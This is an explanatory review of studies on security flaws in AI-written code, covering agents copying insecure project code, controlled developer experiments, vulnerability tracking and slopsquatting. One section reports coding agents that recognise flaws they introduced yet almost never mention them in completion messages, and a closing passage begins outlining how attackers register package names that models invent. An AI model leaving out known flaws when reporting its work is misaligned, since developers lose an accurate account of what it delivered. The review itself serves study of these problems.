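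One of these tasks came from OpenSC, a program for working with smart cards. The missing code had to add two bytes to a file path stored in a fixed-size buffer. Code in another file did nearly the same thing for a different card. When that code checked that the path would still fit, GPT-5.6 Sol copied the block, including the check, and the result withstood the attack. When the check was absent, the model still copied the block, and the attack crashed the program.

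Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from 91% to 42%. A solution counted as successful if the project could be built and the known attack no longer crashed it, which is a weaker check of function than the backend tests.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger here because agents have to read the surrounding code to complete it, whereas they could ignore the neighbouring backends. The choice of tasks probably contributed too. Every task had closely matching code elsewhere in the project, which was all secure in one version and all insecure in the other, whereas many real projects contain a mixture. The experiment also had no version without similar code, so it can't show how much of the gap came from insecure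 examples doing harm and how much from secure examples helping.

The agents mostly copied flaws that were relevant to the task. Neighbouring backends had small and inconsistent effects when they contained only types of vulnerability that could not arise in the new application. This may help explain an earlier result that seems to contradict the study. *SoK* (2025), a review that includes its own experiments, gave six models either a vulnerable function or its repaired version. The vulnerable examples increased flaws by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. Each prompt contained a single example, while the agents could search a project and choose what to copy. The 5.5% increase is also not far from the 7.8-point gap in the backend experiment, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

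Simpler tools can also copy flaws. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) tested assistants that suggest a developer's next edit. In one test, an unsafe SQL query was left in the editing history before the assistant suggested an edit to a file that used safe queries. According to Sun and colleagues, the paper showed that insecure patterns can spread into the suggestions.

### How instructions change the copying

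Developers often tell agents to follow a project's existing style. In the backend experiment, this instruction strengthened the influence of both secure and insecure neighbouring code. For GLM 5.3, the loss beside insecure code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between the secure and insecure versions widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

A second instruction was to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. It narrowed the gap for every agent in the C and C++ projects. In the backend experiment, compared with no instruction, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents told to be careful also benefited less from secure neighbours than agents told to follow the style. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning makes agents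 rely less on existing code in general, but doesn't help them reject only the insecure parts.

The third instruction was a general hint to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. It substantially improved the backends that agents wrote without neighbouring code, which supports the view that unstated requirements are a cause of flaws. It also helped in the C and C++ projects, but the surrounding code still mattered. With the hint, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 100% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 68% when it was not. Across the five agents, this gap was still 11 to 32 percentage points with either the warning or the hint.

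### Finding a flaw and failing to mention it

Sun and colleagues then asked three agents about C and C++ code in which the agents had just reproduced the known flaw. One question was simply whether the code contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the flaw in 75.8% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64.2%. General warnings and reports of unrelated bugs did not count as identifying it.

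The agents rarely raised the problem without being asked. Sun and colleagues checked the message each agent wrote after finishing the task. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of the cases where its code contained it, and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did. A developer who read only these messages would nearly always have thought the work was finished and sound.

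In a separate branch of the conversation, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 75% to 79% of cases, the agents answered that they had followed another part of the project, which had a similar vulnerability. A model's later explanation may not describe what produced the code, but this one is consistent with the main experiment, where changing the existing code changed the result.

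Sun and colleagues describe this as a misalignment between knowledge and behaviour, in which agents put consistency with the project ahead of security. Another possible explanation is that the agents never checked for the flaw until the question prompted them to. The study can't show which is right, partly because the researchers could read the reasoning of only one agent, GLM 5.3.

The agents may also be worse at recognising flaws than they appear. The researchers asked only about code that they knew to be vulnerable, so they could not measure how often the agents would find fault with safe code. When Le and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge programs from their source code, it caught 72% of the vulnerable ones but also flagged 50% of the secure ones. Xu and colleagues found that models that examined and revised their own drafts produced safe code 54.9% of the time, compared with 91.2% for models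 that received a list of relevant dangers before they started. A separate review can still be useful, but a developer who relies on one has to deal with both missed flaws and false alarms.

### Do flaws build up over repeated edits?

If agents copy insecure code, each flaw that a team accepts could become a template for more. Sun and colleagues infer that a single careless contribution, from a person or a weaker model, could start a cycle in which even the best agents spread the mistake. They found some support for this, since five neighbouring applications affected agents more strongly than one did. But every experiment ended after a single change, so the long-run cycle is a prediction. Copying could also help a project, because secure examples made new code safer. The outcome would depend on the code a project started with and how quickly people repaired its flaws.

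Two other studies followed code through many rounds of editing, mainly with GPT-4o, a much older model. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short C and Java programs in which neither scanners nor experts had found any vulnerabilities. They asked the model to improve each program ten times in a row, with no human changes in between. The programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds, which must be relative to an early round because the original programs had none.

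The number of vulnerabilities depended on what the researchers asked for. Requests for new features led to 158 in total, requests for speed to 124, vague requests for improvement to 67 and requests for better security to 38. In one case, the model began speeding up a program by removing a check on the size of its input. The model introduced flaws even when asked to improve security, often by misusing standard encryption functions or replacing them with its own. Programs that became more complex also tended to have more vulnerabilities, so some of the increase may reflect the growth of the code. People making the same ten rounds of changes might also have added flaws, but the study did not include them.

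In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 such sequences with GPT-4o. After ten rounds, 43.7% had more vulnerabilities than at the start. When the prompts explicitly asked the model to strengthen security, the share was still 28.6%.

They also tried rejecting any edit that caused a new warning from a static analysis tool. With this rule, the share of sequences that lost a safeguard without triggering the tool rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. Such a tool may not flag an edit that deletes a check, because the remaining code can look normal.

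Repeated editing does not have to make code less secure. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its programs over five rounds, telling it each time which attacks had succeeded. The share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 61% to 87%. When the feedback came instead from a language model that read the code, that model rated more of the programs as secure, but the hidden tests showed no improvement.

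## Do developers with an assistant write less secure code than developers without one?

The best-known experiment on this question, from 2022, found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code. Two studies published in 2026, whose participants were mostly working developers, found no significant difference. In both, nearly everyone's code had security flaws, with or without an assistant.

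A fair test gives two groups of developers the same task, lets only one group use an assistant, and assigns people at random so that skill evens out between the groups. A model's failure rate alone is not enough to answer the question, because developers edit and reject what an assistant suggests, and without one they might copy something worse from a website.

### Two early experiments, mostly with students

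The first two experiments of this kind tested versions of OpenAI's Codex from 2021 and 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, about 85% of them students, short security-related tasks in three programming languages. A randomly chosen 33 could use Codex in a window next to the editor, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours. The table shows the share of answers without security mistakes, including some that didn't work. The last row adds up figures from the paper's breakdown.

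| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on every task except the one in C, where the results were mixed. In the encryption task, assisted participants more often used trivial ciphers, such as ones that replace each letter with another.

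The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and allowed for experience and security training, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.056). One much-cited gap is also doubtful. In the paper's text, 36% of database answers were open to SQL injection with the assistant and 7% without, but in the results table the second figure is 21%. The group without the assistant had 14 people, so the discrepancy is between one person and three, and with three the gap would not be statistically significant.

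In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues gave 58 students up to two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping-list program. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw Codex suggestions as they typed. Three researchers then read the code together, without knowing which group had written it, and marked every flaw they found.

The assisted students averaged fewer severe flaws per line. The researchers also tested whether the assisted group's true rate could be more than 10% higher than the other group's, a margin they borrowed from medical trials. They could rule that out for code that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for code that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

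### Why the early results differ

These two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sandoval and colleagues used only C, and the one C task in the other experiment showed no clear harm either. The harm appeared in Python and JavaScript, where the security of an answer often depended on a single choice, such as which cipher to use or how to build a database query. Codex often suggested an insecure option. In the shopping list program, the most common flaw was failing to check that a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) was valid, and both the students and Codex often made this mistake.

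The two studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues labelled each answer as a whole, so one serious mistake made it insecure, however long it was. Sandoval and colleagues divided the number of flaws by the number of lines, which favours longer code. Experience explains little of the difference in results, because the participants in both studies were mostly students. Sample size matters more, because only 14 people in Perry and colleagues' study worked without an assistant, so each of them moved that group's result by seven percentage points.

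### Working developers with newer assistants

Few studies have both observed developers at work and measured the security of their code. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) list only three before their own in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. Two are the experiments above. In the third, Owura Asare and colleagues gave C tasks to 25 students and professionals, who wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot when the problem was complex and equally secure code with or without it when the problem was simple.

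Mousavi and colleagues hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing website. Each did two tasks in Java, one with Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one involved Copilot. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets users grant a program access without giving it their password. The researchers told participants that their code would be evaluated for security.

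Copilot helped developers get their code working. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

None of the programs was fully secure. In the connection task, no program checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have posed as the server. Eighteen programs written with Copilot and nineteen written without it used outdated encryption protocols or didn't specify a version. In the Gmail task, every program the researchers analysed lacked the same standard protections against forged or intercepted authorisation requests.

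When every program fails, the overall result can't show which group did better, but the counts of individual mistakes were also nearly the same. Another weakness of the Gmail comparison is that the researchers judged only programs that worked or nearly worked, so the group without Copilot consisted of people who could get that far alone. More experienced developers were more likely to finish, which may have made unassisted work look safer.

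The difference in working code also affects security, because a program that doesn't work is unlikely to be released. Copilot doubled the number of developers who ended up with a program that worked but was insecure, from 10 to 20.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study of 159 developers recruited on another freelancing platform. A third of them used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. They had two days to write part of a Python web application, including user registration and login. The researchers asked them to pay attention to security and gave each working submission one point for each of five flaws it avoided.

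The average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but Jost and colleagues planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit. The overall scores do not suggest that Gemini made the code less secure. The table shows how many working submissions contained each flaw.

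| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Cross-site request forgery lets a malicious website make a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. Hardly any developers in this study prevented it, and using Gemini made no difference. Gemini seems to have helped most with password storage and SQL injection. Veracode found a similar pattern in models working alone, which usually avoided SQL injection but rarely avoided cross-site scripting. Developers without AI in this study also rarely avoided cross-site scripting, so a model's high failure rate on it doesn't by itself show that the model is worse than a person.

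Programming experience had a clearer effect than Gemini. About five more years of it raised the odds of avoiding a given flaw by 23%.

The groups may not have been fully comparable. Jost and colleagues excluded 30 of the original 189 participants for using the wrong tools, or none, and dropping people after assignment can make the groups less balanced. Because participants worked remotely, the researchers also had to rely on participants' own reports of their AI use.

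Neither of the 2026 studies tested a coding agent, although most professional developers now use one. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent writes less code and reviews more, so results from chat and autocomplete tools may not apply. *From Preventive to Reactive* describes developers who learned to program before AI tools, adopted them mid-career or have always had them. They increasingly thought about security when reviewing code rather than while writing it. The security of the code therefore depends more on how critically people review an assistant's work.

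### Do assistants make developers overconfident?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Perry and colleagues looked for it by asking participants how secure they thought each answer was and how much they trusted the assistant. They also recorded which of the assistant's outputs participants copied.

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it rated theirs. People with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more than people with secure ones. One participant who was unsure about a detail of an encryption key said, "I'll trust my AI for now", and planned to test it later.

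The 2026 studies found that many developers were overconfident with and without AI, although an assistant may make them more so. Mousavi and colleagues asked participants after each task whether they had solved it securely. Every program had flaws, but developers acknowledged this after only 3 of 44 tasks done with Copilot and 8 of 44 done without it. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these answers. In Jost and colleagues' study, participants in all three groups rated the security of their own code at between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, although their code avoided only about two of the five flaws on average.

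In Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants who did more than copy the assistant's output tended to write more secure code. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Participants who repeatedly used its last answer as their next prompt often accepted the final result, but that result was less likely to be secure. In the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, while the others copied 22%.

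These patterns don't prove that editing made the code safer, because participants chose how to work. Someone who knows which cipher to use is more likely both to change a bad suggestion and to submit a secure answer. Among users of paid Gemini, people with security experience did worse on average than people without it (2.00 versus 2.68). Jost and colleagues suggest that the experienced developers may have been overconfident, but the overall effect of security experience was not statistically significant.

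Only two of the 44 developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study deliberately raised security with Copilot. One asked for a security review of the Gmail program and received useful advice but did not act on it. As a better test of such requests, the researchers later reopened 38 of the participants' conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice. This helped with well-known mistakes. In the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 programs with an unsafe or unspecified protocol version and added the missing check on the server's name in 42% of cases. In the Gmail task, it did not mention several of the missing protections.

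### Human and AI code compared at scale

Developers are expensive to recruit, so some researchers compare large collections of code instead. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took Python and Java functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects, had three models write their own versions from each function's written description, and scanned all the code with Semgrep. On average, the models produced about 5,000 more vulnerable functions than people did in Python and 18,000 more in Java, in a collection of over 500,000 samples.

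*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), by the same researchers, extends the comparison to C and covers 787,562 pairs of functions. In Python and Java, the models' code again had more security warnings than human code, and more severe ones. In C, it had fewer high-severity warnings about memory handling.

These comparisons are large, but the models and the developers were not doing quite the same job. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, averaging 6.6 lines compared with 12.8 in Python and 11.4 compared with 26.4 in C. Improta and colleagues think the models left out work that the descriptions didn't mention, such as handling errors and unusual inputs. In C, the models may have triggered fewer warnings just because they wrote less code. In Python and Java, they produced more warnings in fewer lines, which makes those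 results look worse for the models. Empty answers to 19,612 of the Python descriptions also lowered one model's warning count.

The human code also had the advantage of coming from projects whose developers may have reviewed and repaired it over the years, while the models' versions were first drafts. The models, such as DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, were also fairly weak. Improta and colleagues tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found security warnings in about a third of its answers, but they had picked those tasks from the most error-prone in their collection, so this isn't its rate on ordinary work.

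In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) argue that a fairer comparison would give people and models identical instructions and run their code in identical environments. Researchers would also match a model with people of comparable skill and check that the code works before judging its security. They argue that Cotroneo and colleagues' comparison did not use identical instructions, because the models received a description extracted from finished code, while the original programmers had started from a different task. They also discuss an experiment that gave both sides the same instructions for 72 tasks, but one person wrote all of the human code.

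The choice of test cases can also bias a comparison in the models' favour. Mousavi and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Asare and colleagues gave Copilot situations where programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the original flaw in about a third of cases. As with the SusVibes tasks, a person had failed in every case, so the result doesn't show that Copilot is three times safer than people.

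### Flaws per line and flaws per developer

Even a fair comparison of code can miss a change in the total number of flaws. Suppose a developer at the online shop writes 5,000 lines a month with one flaw per 1,000 lines, which makes 5 flaws a month. With an assistant, the same developer produces 15,000 lines a month at the same rate, which makes 15. Researchers who measured flaws per line would report that the assistant had no effect on security, but the shop would have three times as many flaws to find and fix. To keep the total at 5, the assistant would have to reduce the rate per line by two-thirds.

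Whether the shop is worse off depends partly on what the extra lines do. If they provide three times as many features, each feature is as safe as before, and the shop gets more software in return for the added risk. If the assistant wrote the same features in three times as many lines, each feature contains three times as many flaws.

Limited review time can make the increase larger. Suppose a colleague has time to read 5,000 lines a month and catches 60% of the flaws in them. Without the assistant, the colleague reads all the code, catches 3 of the 5 flaws and misses 2. With it, output triples to 15,000 lines containing 15 flaws. The colleague can read only a third of the code and still catches 3, so 12 flaws get past review, six times as many as before.

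Sandoval and colleagues' experiment had a similar result on a smaller scale. Each group had 29 students, and the assisted group finished more functions.

| Functions that compiled | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 139 | 204 |
| Severe flaws per function | 2.09 | 2.21 |
| Severe flaws in total | 290 | 451 |

The assisted students had slightly fewer severe flaws per line, 6% more per function and 56% more in total. Most of the increase in the total came from the additional functions they wrote. In a real project, the unassisted students would eventually have had to write those functions too, adding flaws of their own, so the 56% mostly reflects how much sooner the assisted students introduced flaws.

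Assistants may not raise output nearly as much as in the shop example. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, cites an experiment with 151 participants in which AI cut the median time to build a feature by 30.7%. Developers who spent all the saved time on similar work would produce about 44% more and, if the rate of flaws stayed the same, introduce about 44% more flaws. But Egli and Balebako cite a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools. Both experiments timed individual tasks, so they don't measure how much code a developer produces in a month with several agents working at once.

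## How many of these flaws reach released software, and do they do harm?

By late March 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 78 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to code that carried an AI assistant's signature. The true number is almost certainly higher, but nobody has measured it. There are few well-documented cases of people losing money or data because of such a flaw.

Researchers can look for these flaws outside the laboratory in three main ways: by scanning public files whose authors say an assistant wrote them, by scanning companies' private code, and by working back from a registered vulnerability to the change that introduced it. The first two methods count suspicious code, which may never run where an attacker can reach it. The third counts confirmed flaws, but it works only for published code and only when the assistant left a trace.

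### Public files labelled as AI-written

Some developers label AI-written code with a comment such as "generated with ChatGPT". In an early study of GitHub projects, Yujia Fu and colleagues used such labels to collect 733 snippets written by GitHub Copilot and two similar tools. Using static analysis, they found security weaknesses in about 30% of the Python snippets and 24% of the JavaScript ones.

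Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, did the same on a larger scale. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot", which returned 82,413 files. Most were duplicates, text documents or programs in languages that their scanner, CodeQL, does not support. They analysed 7,703 files, more than 90% of them credited to ChatGPT. CodeQL found no listed weakness in 87.9% of the files.

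Between 16% and 19% of the Python code had a weakness, depending on the assistant, compared with about 9% of the JavaScript and 3% to 7% of the TypeScript. More thorough scanning of Python doesn't explain the difference, because CodeQL checks for fewer types of weakness in Python than in the other two languages. CodeQL reported 4,241 flaws in total, an average of four or five per affected file.

Ordinary files, unlike Veracode's tasks, contain a lot of code with no bearing on security, which helps explain why the rate here is 12% and Veracode's is 44%. Fu and colleagues' higher figures are harder to explain, but they used several scanners, which usually find more flaws than the single scanner Schreiber and Tippe used.

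Schreiber and Tippe's sample of code credited to AI assistants is unrepresentative because, as they point out, many developers never credit the assistant, particularly in professional work. They also treated all code from the crediting comment onward as the assistant's, so their results may include code that a person wrote further down the file. The method does not show whether a file belongs to software that anyone uses. The files also date from a time when people pasted answers from a chat window, before coding agents were common.

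Later studies rely on Git, the system in which most developers record their changes as commits. Some assistants sign their commits, for instance by listing themselves as co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) examines signed commits in more than 6,000 repositories, using static analysis to scan the code just before and just after each one. If a security warning appears only in the second scan, that commit introduced it. The researchers then check whether the problem is still in the latest version of the project.

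*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) uses a classifier to identify AI-written code in the 1,000 most prominent GitHub repositories and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. Some types of weakness were more common in the code the classifier tagged as AI-written, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects. Where people reviewed the code superficially, the flaws lasted longer and spread to more files. These results depend on the classifier's accuracy. If it sometimes mistakes formulaic human code for AI-written code, that would also produce nearly identical passages in unrelated projects.

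### Company repositories

Most commercial code is private, so only the companies that own it and the vendors they hire can scan it in bulk. Apiiro, which sells code-security software, published the best-known figures in September 2025. Across its customers' repositories, AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 security findings a month by June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2024. Developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits as colleagues without them.

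Apiiro can see code that academic researchers cannot, and much of it runs real products. But each finding is an alert from Apiiro's own tools and may be a false alarm or a minor problem. Outsiders can't check the data, and Apiiro profits when teams look for help with the alerts. The tenfold rise may also reflect more AI-written code rather than riskier code. The number is still relevant to the teams who have to deal with the alerts.

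### How Georgia Tech traces a vulnerability to an assistant

Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker run by the Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech, lists registered vulnerabilities that AI assistants introduced, covering disclosures from May 2025 onward. Suppose the shop's search function is part of an open-source program, an assistant wrote the unsafe version A, and a researcher reports the SQL injection. The tracker would handle the report as follows.

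1. It collects the advisory (the public notice of the flaw) from databases such as the CVE register and GitHub's own list.
2. It looks for the commit that repaired the flaw, using links in the advisory or a search of GitHub. Here, that commit replaced the joined query with placeholders.
3. It runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, on the code that the repair touched. This leads back to the commit that added version A.
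4. It checks that commit for signs of about 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or the email address of a bot.
5. If it finds one, a language model studies the repair to understand the flaw and then judges whether the signed commit really caused it. The tracker drops cases in which the model finds no likely connection.

Many cases are excluded at the second step. According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* page, the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories by March 24, 2026, but had a fix to work from for only 24% of them.

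The third step can lead to the wrong commit, because the command names the last programmer to change the line, even if that programmer only re-indented it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), whose experiments required finding the commits that introduced vulnerabilities, calls automatic attribution unreliable and says that AI agents improve it but do not solve the problem.

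Signatures can also lead to flaws being wrongly attributed to an assistant. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for coding agents in the commits that advisories refer to, warns that developers declare this information themselves and that a tool's name can match a person's. Claude and Devin, for example, are also first names. Even a genuine signature shows only that the assistant took part in the commit, so a person may have written the faulty line. The language model in the last step can reject an unrelated commit, but it can't determine whether the person or the assistant wrote a particular line.

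### What the count shows

Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, an article from April 2026, reports that the tracker found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025 and 56 in the first three months of 2026. The monthly figures for 2026 were 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. Of these 74 cases, 14 were critical and 25 were high-severity. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* dates the total of 74 to March 20, so the March figure doesn't cover the whole month. Four days later the tracker's page showed 78 cases, 43 of them critical or high-severity. That is the most recent count available, and it is more than eight months old.

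Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, thinks the real total is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* explains this estimate using the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and relies heavily on AI-written code, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because its developers removed most of the signatures.

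Even if an assistant caused every one of OpenClaw's advisories, the undercount there would be about fifteenfold. Zhao's estimate uses a lower multiplier, but it is an informed guess that rests largely on projects like OpenClaw, where developers used assistants heavily and erased the traces. The undercount would be smaller in a project where people write most of the code by hand or leave the assistants' signatures in place.

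OpenClaw also accounts for about 20 of the 74 confirmed cases, more than a quarter. Five of the ten recent cases on the tracker's page are from OpenClaw, and those five all affected versions that were released in February or March 2026. Part of the steep rise that spring may therefore reflect how closely people were examining one popular new program.

### Which assistants appear most often

Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March, and GitHub Copilot for 4. The Register lists two more for Devin and one each for Cursor and Aether. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace, so these counts don't show that Claude Code writes the least secure code.

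Usage figures support this. In JetBrains' survey, about twice as many developers used Claude Code at work as used Copilot, but in the March cases the ratio was nearly seven to one. Some of the gap could be because agents write more code at a time. The tracker's data can't separate that from the effect of signatures.

### Does a low count mean safe code?

The 78 cases make up less than 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories. Zhao attributes this low share to blind spots in detection. He told The Register that Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, so if the share were accurate, AI-written code would be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code, which he does not find credible.

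He is right that the count is not a rate, but the comparison overstates the gap between expected and found cases. If assistants' commits were as risky as everyone else's, they would account for 4% of the 46,831 advisories, or about 1,870, which is 24 times the number found. But the tracker could investigate only the 24% of advisories with a known repair, about 11,200. Four percent of those is about 450, or six times the number found.

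The age of the code could explain much of the rest. People often discover a vulnerability years after the code was written, so many advisories from early 2026 must concern code older than any coding agent. Claude Code's 4% is its share of the newest commits, most of which nobody had yet examined closely. The count would be low for now even if the tracker detected every signature, and it should rise as the code ages.

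For the same reason, the growth in cases doesn't show that assistants are getting worse. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data from about October 2025 and none in the previous edition. By spring 2026, Zhao put the total at over 15 million. The two totals come from different methods, but signed commits evidently grew at least as fast as confirmed flaws.

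The census also found that people had to repair code soon after an agent's commit less often than chance would predict. This favours the assistants, because such repairs should be more common than chance if agents' commits often caused bugs. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, the most likely explanation is that developers mostly give these agents bug fixes and maintenance. The test covers bugs of every kind, so it is weak evidence about security flaws, which can stay unnoticed for years.

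### More registered vulnerabilities, mostly because AI finds them

In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that the CVE register had added more than 100,000 entries that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase to AI, but mainly because AI tools have become good at finding flaws, including old ones that people wrote, rather than because of flaws in AI-written code.

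Google's security analysts also see AI changing how quickly flaws are found. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports from Google's data that monthly disclosures doubled during 2026 and that half of the flaws AI discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

The evidence that AI-assisted discovery caused the surge in CVEs is good, though incomplete. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, which implies an increase of roughly 11,000. The two lists it used to identify AI discoveries contained 1,061 vulnerabilities, about a tenth of that increase. Many researchers presumably use AI without saying so, so the records undercount AI discoveries, as they do AI-written code. Some of the new CVEs may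 well be flaws that assistants introduced, but the totals can't show how many.

### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of registered vulnerabilities. VulnCheck keeps a list of those with evidence of real attacks. Garrity counted 495 additions in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. According to Clubic, it was still near 1.4% in November.

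The ratio fell because the number of CVEs grew faster than the number of exploited ones, which still rose by 10% over the previous six months. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation also dropped, from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The figure for 2026 may still grow, because evidence of an attack can surface months or years after the flaw becomes public.

AI-discovered flaws were no more dangerous by this measure. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%. Google found that half of such flaws allow remote code execution, but a severe flaw can still attract no attackers, for example because few people run the affected program.

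Nobody has published an exploitation rate for flaws that assistants wrote. If attackers exploited them at the general rate of 1.4%, the tracker's 78 cases would include about one exploited flaw, and Zhao's estimated 400 to 700 would include six to ten. The real rate could be lower, because many AI-written projects are small and have few users worth attacking. It could also be higher, because developers who rely on the same models get the same bugs, as Zhao warns in Georgia Tech's article, so an attacker who finds one pattern can search for it in thousands of repositories.

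### Documented cases

The tracker's cases show what an attacker could do with flaws that assistants introduce. A critical flaw in Anchorr, a program that works with the chat service Discord, let an ordinary Discord user plant a script in one of its menus and use it to steal all the program's stored secrets. In MyTube, someone without an account could register a passkey, a substitute for a password, and become an administrator. In both cases, the evidence that an assistant was involved is a Claude Code signature on the commit. Georgia Tech SSLab does not record whether anyone attacked either program.

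A flaw in Moonwell, a service for borrowing and lending cryptocurrency, did cost money. In February 2026, Moonwell introduced new code for pricing cbETH, a token that people pledge as security for loans. The code should have multiplied the token's price in ether, another cryptocurrency, by the price of ether in dollars. It left out this multiplication, so Moonwell valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders repaid tiny amounts of debt and took the tokens in return, which left the service with about $1.8 million in bad debt.

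GitHub's public record of the change lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. This is strong evidence that the assistant helped write the code, but it doesn't prove that the model, rather than a person, made the mistake. Moonwell's developers also accepted the change, so the loss was partly due to a failure of review.

In March 2025 the founder of Enrichlead, a small online sales tool, announced that he had built it with the AI editor Cursor and no handwritten code. Within days he reported that strangers were getting around the subscription, using up his paid access to other companies' services and filling the database with junk. The only evidence that Cursor wrote the code is his own statement, but he made it before the attack, when he had no reason to blame an assistant. How much he lost is unclear.

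Enrichlead was a private website, and the CVE register mainly covers software that other people install. A flaw like this one would normally get no CVE record, so the tracker would not include it even if the code were clearly marked as written by an assistant. The same is true of most software that companies write for their own use, including the online shop's search page.

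## What happens when an assistant names a package that does not exist?

Usually, nobody has published a package under that name, so the installation fails and the developer gets an error message. The danger is that someone may notice the invented name and publish a package under it. The same command would then install that person's code.

In the best recent measurements, capable models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and people registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. Invented names have spread through real projects, and malware has appeared under at least one such name. However, none of the well-known cases is a confirmed attack from start to finish.

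### How slopsquatting works

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, described how attackers could exploit invented names, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides slopsquatting into six steps. At the online shop, it would go like this:

1. The attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and notes which packages in the answers don't exist.
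2. The attacker publishes malware under some of those names.
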